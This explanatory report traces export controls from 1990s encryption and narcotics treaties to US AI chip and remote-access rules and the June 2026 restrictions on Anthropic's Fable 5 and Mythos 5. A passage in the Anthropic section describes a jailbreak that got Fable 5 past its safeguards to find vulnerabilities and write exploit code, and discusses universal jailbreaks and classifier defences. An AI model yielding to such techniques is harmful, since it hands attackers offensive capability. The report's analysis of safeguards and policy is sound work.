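American customers could use keys of any length, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. US intelligence agencies could read foreign messages encrypted with the weaker version, but so could anyone else with enough computers. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in about eight days using spare time on ordinary research computers. A fixed key length gave less protection every year because computers kept getting faster.

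Strong encryption was also leaving the United States without a licence. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering charges against him and dropped the case in January 1996. In 1994, the State Department had ruled that a textbook containing encryption code could be exported freely but a disk with the same code could not. PGP's supporters used this distinction by publishing its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

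Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rules in court as a restriction on free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 but later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. Software companies objected that programmers in other countries could build strong encryption from published methods, so the limit sent foreign customers to competitors without keeping the technology from those customers.

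The government first tried to allow longer keys in exchange for access to encrypted messages. From January 1997 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let authorities obtain the key to a message. Few customers wanted key recovery. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products later that year.

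In January 2000 the government largely abandoned key-length limits. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government of the code's web address. Sales to embargoed countries remained illegal, and some sales to foreign governments still required a licence.

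The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, because large companies obeyed the rules even though determined users could get PGP. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still supported the weak export-grade keys left over from the controls, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. Open-weight models could undercut limits on what AI companies sell, much as PGP undercut the encryption controls.

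### A yearly total for each country

The narcotics treaties cover goods that people can count and weigh. In the 1920s factories made far more morphine, heroin and cocaine than doctors needed, and the surplus supplied illegal markets. Governments responded with a convention signed at Geneva in July 1931, whose text appears in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 863* (1931). The convention limited the manufacture and import of each drug to the amount countries expected to need for medicine and science.

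Each country had to submit an annual estimate for each drug. Four experts, known as the Supervisory Body, examined the estimates and made their own for countries that submitted none, including countries that had not joined the treaty. The UN drugs office's *The international system of narcotics control* calls the inclusion of non-members an important step because it put an international interest ahead of separate national ones. Without estimates for non-members, manufacturers could have sent their surplus to those countries.

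The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, which governments amended in 1972, replaced the earlier treaty and merged the Supervisory Body with a separate board that had monitored the trade. Krishnamoorthy (1962) recalls that negotiators in 1931 had thought it unusual for one body to set estimates and then supervise compliance. By 1961 the two bodies shared a secretariat, and three of the Supervisory Body's four members also sat on the board, so few people saw a reason to keep them separate.

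The International Narcotics Control Board now has 13 members. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects three from candidates nominated by the World Health Organization and ten from those nominated by governments. Members may not hold positions that could impair their impartiality. This makes the Board more independent than CoCom, whose delegates represented the sellers' governments. However, Krishnamoorthy notes that the 1925 rules had barred members from any office that made them directly dependent on their governments. The 1961 wording is looser and might allow a serving official to join.

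Under Article 19, a country's total for most drugs is:

consumption + use in making other drugs + additions to special government stocks + the amount needed to bring ordinary stocks up to their target.

Suppose a country expects its patients to use 80 kg of a drug and its factories to turn 15 kg into other medicines. It has 20 kg in stock and wants to hold 25 kg at the end of the year. It needs nothing for special stocks, so its total is

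80 + 15 + 0 + (25 − 20) = 100 kg.

For opium and synthetic drugs, the country may use its planned production as the total if that is higher.

Under Article 12, the Board examines governments' estimates and can ask for an explanation. If a country misses the deadline, the Board sets the estimate itself, as far as possible. Under the original text (United Nations, 1964), the Board could only confirm a government's estimate or change it with that government's consent. Since the 1972 amendment, it has also been able to publish its own figure when it and the government disagree.

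Article 21 then caps what a country may make and import in a year at the sum of what it consumes, turns into other drugs, exports, adds to ordinary stocks and acquires for special purposes. Except for exports, each amount counts only up to the relevant estimate, so a country can't justify extra imports by using more than it forecast. The Board deducts any excess remaining at the end of the year from the next year's total.

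Under the narcotics treaties, governments also check individual shipments. An exporter needs an authorisation from its own government, which must first see a certificate showing that the importing government approves the purchase. After delivery, the importing government returns the authorisation, marked with the amount that arrived. CoCom had no comparable record of what Toshiba Machine had delivered.

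A yearly limit works well for drugs because patients use them up. AI chips keep working for years, so a limit on a country's chips has to account for the ones it already has.

### When a country exceeds its total

Suppose the country with a total of 100 kg neither makes nor exports the drug. It has already received 90 kg this year, and a hospital supplier orders another 20 kg, which would bring imports to 110 kg. Article 31 forbids governments from knowingly allowing exports above the importing country's total, so the exporter's government may approve only 10 kg. To receive the other 10 kg, the importing country must send the Board a supplementary estimate explaining why it needs more.

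An exporting government may not know what other countries have already shipped. If it approves all 20 kg by mistake, the excess will appear in the quarterly trade figures that countries send to the Board. These figures are due within a month of the quarter's end, so the Board may not see a shipment made in early January until the end of April.

Article 21(4) allows the Board to notify exporting countries once the figures show that shipments have exceeded the total. Countries that have joined the convention must then stop authorising exports of that drug to the importing country for the rest of the year. There are two exceptions:

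- The importing country submits a supplementary estimate covering both the excess and any further amount it needs. In the example, a country that has received 110 kg and needs another 15 kg must add 25 kg, which raises its total to 125 kg.
- In exceptional cases, the exporting government considers the shipment essential for treating the sick.

The stop is automatic only after the Board decides to send the notice. The 1931 convention was stricter, because it required the Board to notify every member immediately and counted authorised exports that had not yet shipped. It also required exporting governments to check with the Board before authorising an order of 5 kg or more of the more tightly controlled drugs for a country outside the treaties. This check prevented an excess, whereas Article 21(4) applies after one has happened.

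The Board has weaker powers over a country that seriously breaks the convention in other ways. Under Article 14, it can ask the government for an explanation, call for remedies and then report the matter to the other member countries. As a last resort, it can recommend that they stop trading drugs with that country, but the recommendation isn't binding. The drug-policy research groups IDPC and GDPO (2023) pointed out that the Board had never made such a recommendation.

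A 1953 protocol on opium had included the stronger powers of mandatory embargo and local inspection, but Krishnamoorthy explains that the Single Convention omitted both because they had not won general acceptance. Governments were willing to accept a binding stop on imports if it depended on comparing recorded shipments with an estimate that the importing country could revise. They were less willing to let the Board impose an embargo based on its own judgement of their conduct.

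### Shortages of pain relief

The estimates system was supposed to provide enough medicine as well as prevent a surplus, but it has done badly at providing enough. In its report for 2014, the Board estimated that 17 per cent of the world's population, mainly in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, used 92 per cent of the morphine. About 5.5 billion people, three-quarters of the world's population, had little or no access to opioid medicines such as morphine. Many people in poorer countries therefore go through cancer or surgery without adequate pain relief.

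Critics blame the emphasis on preventing misuse, which has encouraged governments to adopt strict prescription rules and made doctors afraid of prosecution. The Board replies that the world produces enough raw material and that the treaty doesn't prevent countries from importing more. The Board blames low estimates of need, a lack of trained staff, fear of addiction, cost and unnecessarily strict national rules. In 2012 the Board and the World Health Organization published a guide to help governments estimate their needs more accurately.

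A country can raise its total at any time, as the Board says, but an estimate based on past use will stay low if patients couldn't get the drug before. The treaty also deals with surplus much more firmly than with shortage. The 1961 text didn't explicitly give the Board the task of ensuring that medicines were available, and governments added that task only in 1972. Importing too much can lead to a binding stop, but a country that imports far too little faces no comparable requirement to buy more. The Board can publish a higher estimate for that country and recommend technical or financial help, but it can't supply the medicine or make the government order it.

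## How does the United States limit the export of computing power?

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and US export rules still apply to those chips after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS has limited who may buy advanced chips since 2022 and who may rent them in large numbers since November 2026.

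### The first chip controls

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it was above two limits, one for computing power and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, slowed down the data connection on its chips for China and kept selling them. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the controls. The new version dropped the limit on connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

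TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

Nvidia's H100 chip can carry out about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. It handles 8-bit operations about twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. The 2023 rule required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

The 2023 rule also covered exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It didn't specify whether this included a Chinese company that only rented the chips, and the dispute over the latest rule is partly about what "for an entity" means.

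### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published a worldwide licensing system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that divided countries into three groups. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from "malicious actors" while still supplying buyers that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

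| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | No ceiling for companies with headquarters in the group |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore | A ceiling for each country |
| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

A country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. It could double this limit by signing an agreement with the US government. Orders didn't count towards the limit or need a licence if the buyer stayed below 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

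Like the narcotics treaties, the rule gave each country a total. However, the supplier's government set that total, and an importing country couldn't raise it by submitting a new estimate. The total also covered three years instead of resetting each January.

Data-centre operators could avoid the country ceilings by getting BIS approval. An approved company from the first group had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in that group's countries or the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American operator with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 in India. Companies from the middle group could apply for approval too, with a separate ceiling that rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

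The rule was also the first to put model weights on the US export control list, under the classification number ECCN 4E091. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer had not published its weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the first group were largely exempt. The requirement extended to some weights produced abroad with American technology. BIS planned to raise the threshold as open-weight models improved, because restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one.

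At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the 50,000 H100s allowed under the country ceiling would carry out about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the other limit, 10²⁶ operations, in about two months. A country could therefore have trained a model of this size under the ceiling, but only by devoting nearly all its imported chips to it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and US allies protested (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, 18 months later. The rescission removed the country groups, the programme for approved operators and ECCN 4E091. The government had restricted two hosted models in June 2026 without using that entry.

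The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. In July 2026 it allowed the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies to receive AI chips in the country without a licence. The announcement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), cites the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. It also mentions a promise to match its domestic investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, though this has no bearing on whether it is safe for the recipient to have the chips.

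### The conditions on H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for some chips sold to China with case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips that were already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the limit at about 36,000.

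The ceiling is half of all the chip's sales in the United States since its launch. A chip that has sold well for two years starts with a large allowance, which grows with every American sale. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the seller's allowance would be 500,000, ten times the basic ceiling that the Diffusion Rule would have set for India. BIS can still refuse a licence for exports below the ceiling.

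An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its testing fee. It chooses a sample from each batch and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The testing provides a third-party check on what is being sold, which CoCom lacked when Toshiba Machine misdescribed its milling machines. It doesn't show who uses the chips after delivery.

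The US chip export rule relies on the exporter and its customer to oversee how the chips are used. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and secures the site, and must list any remote users from China and seven other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security agrees. This resembles the consent rights that nuclear suppliers hold over plutonium made in their reactors. But model weights are files that can be copied, and the rule has no equivalent of the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material to track the copies.

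The government collects its 25 per cent cut, which isn't in the rule, through a separate tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. President Trump announced the tariff on 14 January 2026. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and those bound for China must first pass through the United States for testing.

The H200 policy remained in place after the November 2026 changes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a limited pathway for lower-performance chips, while other direct sales to China still face a presumption of denial. It isn't clear how many chips China has received. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) calls the shipments "limited" but gives no number. The 2018 Act generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't easily check how close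 any seller is to its ceiling.

### From buying chips to renting them

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. As the US tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there supplied computing power to customers in China over the internet. Some chips may also have been smuggled onwards, but renting appeared to be legal.

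In November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Later that month, the government imposed a much stricter limit through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

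The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or one of 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application case by case.

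If a data centre starts providing this much computing power after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. BIS can also require a particular company to get a licence for specified items by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

### What the threshold means in chips

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that a data centre can rent to these companies without a licence.

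| Chip | Speed | TPP per chip | Chips that make up 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second | About 36,000 | About 333 |

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a similar estimate from TechCrunch of about 750 H100s or H200s.

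A threshold of about 760 H100s is low for training a leading model. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is also far below Nvidia's own limit of 49 per cent, under which a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented up to 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. It now needs a licence to rent them more than about 760.

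An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several connected sites, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. However, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at every one. It couldn't easily train one large model on these chips, because that would mean linking them, but it could run finished models or many smaller experiments.

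The threshold will also become more restrictive over time unless BIS raises it, because it takes fewer newer chips to reach it and leading models need more computing power to train. Fixed limits on encryption key length became more restrictive in a similar way. BIS could grant more licences to compensate, but companies would then depend on its judgement instead of a published limit.

### Which customers count

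The rule also applies to indirect customers. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 2,000 H100s to a start-up in Canada, which uses them to train a model for a Chinese retailer. The start-up isn't Chinese, but the data centre is providing about 31.6 million TPP "for" a Chinese company. Anyone who knowingly supplies chips for this purpose needs a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same applies if the data centre's customer provides models to a Chinese company. Many AI developers sell to customers in several countries, so the rule could cover companies with no other connection to China.

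Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Suppliers must therefore find out how a data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This makes it risky for suppliers not to ask, and makes private companies responsible for much of the checking.

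An exemption lets online shops and social media companies use rented chips for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, because BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. The supplier must report the arrangement, and systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence for recommendation and ranking systems after 90 days.

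Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so BIS may cut off their future chips. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so operators can't tell exactly which law they would be breaking by serving their present customers without one.

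### Five more countries

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there. It will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports the transactions every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption has a security reason, because the US government can investigate and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage. It covers no other requirement, so American companies still need a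 licence to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers abroad.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export rules. Unlike CoCom, the US government both writes the rules and controls the supply, so it can pressure countries that never agreed to the rules.

### Does the law cover remote access?

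The 2018 Act lets the government control the export, re-export and transfer of items. A customer who rents computing power doesn't receive a chip, and under earlier BIS guidance the export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud services. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing physical controls did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

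BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them, for instance in weapons programmes, and its regulations already count a change of use as a transfer within a country. On this view, BIS is still controlling the chip, and renting it to a Chinese company is one of the uses it can forbid.

That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies, because there is an export to license. It is weaker when a foreign operator rents out chips that it already owns, because the chips stay in the same building under the same owner and only the customer changes. If that change counts as a transfer, little of the earlier guidance on computing services seems to still apply, at least to advanced chips.

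BIS goes further in the rule's introduction, interpreting the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as having always covered a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that they make the prohibition retroactive. Companies had some reason to think renting was allowed, since BIS was asking Congress for the power to restrict it.

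The way the government made the rule has added to the doubts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. WilmerHale sees a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government also used the 2018 Act to bring the rule into force without first asking for comments.

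Courts may not settle the question soon, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the usual judicial review of agency decisions. A company facing penalties could raise the question in its defence, but few suppliers will want to risk their access to American chips to test it. Congress could end most of the uncertainty by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

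## How has the United States limited access to the models themselves?

Chip controls limit who can build and run AI models. In June 2026, the US government also restricted two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which customers used over the internet. That month it also announced a voluntary review of new models and asked OpenAI to release its next models to selected partners first.

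### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

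US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. They had also approved the release, according to a single unnamed person close to the company cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models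 off for everyone and left its other models running.

On 13 June a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The next day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's senior technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost every day for the rest of the month.

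Lutnick sent a second letter on Friday 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and he had decided that the safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners. Those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

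The second letter didn't cover Fable 5, so for a few days some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, which Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Access to Mythos 5 grew more slowly. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have it.

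### What is known about the reason

Lutnick wrote on 12 June that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He gave no details of the evidence, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic.

According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

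Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older Anthropic model. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials gave outsiders no technical findings to compare with it.

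There is a reasonable case for acting before the tests were complete. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general use. The Amazon jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour, but officials might have feared that a universal one would follow and unlock most of what the safeguards blocked. Anthropic has said someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But it objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing models because of them would stop nearly all new releases.

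A jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order depended on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same technique. Semafor reported a different concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits Lutnick's warning about diversion better, but the government hasn't confirmed it in either of the letters reporters have described.

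Anthropic and the US government were already in a dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Nothing published shows that the dispute influenced the order, but the government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't rule it out.

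Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes these to an older model. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

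Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious one was. Anthropic proposes four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure.

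### Is using a model an export?

The government relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. A separate regulation lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

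Both powers cover the export or transfer of items, and it isn't clear that access to a hosted model counts as either. A user in Toronto who types a question receives an answer but no model weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software isn't an export if the provider doesn't hand over source code or technology. Companies had relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggested that BIS lacked the power, an objection that came up again in November over rented chips.

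The government's best argument is based on the information a model gives its user. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, whether or not it is in physical form. An engineer who emails controlled technical information abroad has exported it, and there is a case for treating a model's answer the same way if it gives a foreign user the same information. Mayer Brown considers a narrow reading like this possible, in which BIS would target the models' offensive outputs instead of claiming authority over all AI models. It also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

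However, that argument would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick required a licence for every use of the models, including translating a letter. His order also didn't identify what the models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on this. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the order applied it to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Under BIS's own earlier explanation of the law, the objections are stronger than the case for the order.

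Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the court may never have to decide whether the order was lawful.

If giving a foreigner access to a model can count as an export, any American company that sells AI services abroad, not only Anthropic, could receive a similar letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Mayer Brown suggests that, instead of sending letters, BIS could publish a control on models with specified abilities, using a temporary category that already exists in its rules. Developers would then know in advance what concerned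 the government. However, BIS has since removed one of its published controls, ECCN 4E091, which covered closed model weights until November.

### The review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The process has four steps:

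1. Government agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model that it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners".
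4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify a model.

The government already had a way to test models early. CAISI had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The order instead had an intelligence agency decide which models to cover. Days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

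A voluntary review could also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that large developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It added that storing sensitive model details in government systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

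Officials met the 1 August deadline for finishing the framework. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that in September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework to be published.

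By 13 October the government still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would end safety testing of covered models by foreign government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

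Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. De Mooy argues that this doesn't require secrecy about everything else. Under the encryption and chip rules, officials published the limits but kept their assessment methods classified, and the government could likewise announce which abilities bring a model under review.

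### How a voluntary review came to resemble a licence

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were ready before the framework. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it had shown the models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor described these partners as government-approved, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" towards wider release, and De Mooy says it lasted two weeks.

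Critics concluded that the government was already licensing models. The Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Reddy observed in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had shaped the release of two leading models within weeks of the order.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House AI adviser agrees that the security risks are serious but objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. (The essay carries a note that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views.) The author argues that each week of delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Developers also need large numbers of real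 users to find out where safeguards are too weak or too strict. The author adds that limiting the best models to about 100 organisations would concentrate power.

The essay also predicted, wrongly, that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. Fable 5 returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 reached the public soon afterwards, both before the framework was complete. Approving models without a standard made the delays shorter than the author feared, but it left each release to private negotiation.

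The government's answer rests partly on section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created one by executive order anyway without a law authorising it. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the administration's speed in the Anthropic case, saying that officials had worked "in just two weeks" to protect both security and America's lead in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to support innovation and strengthen the country's cyber defences.

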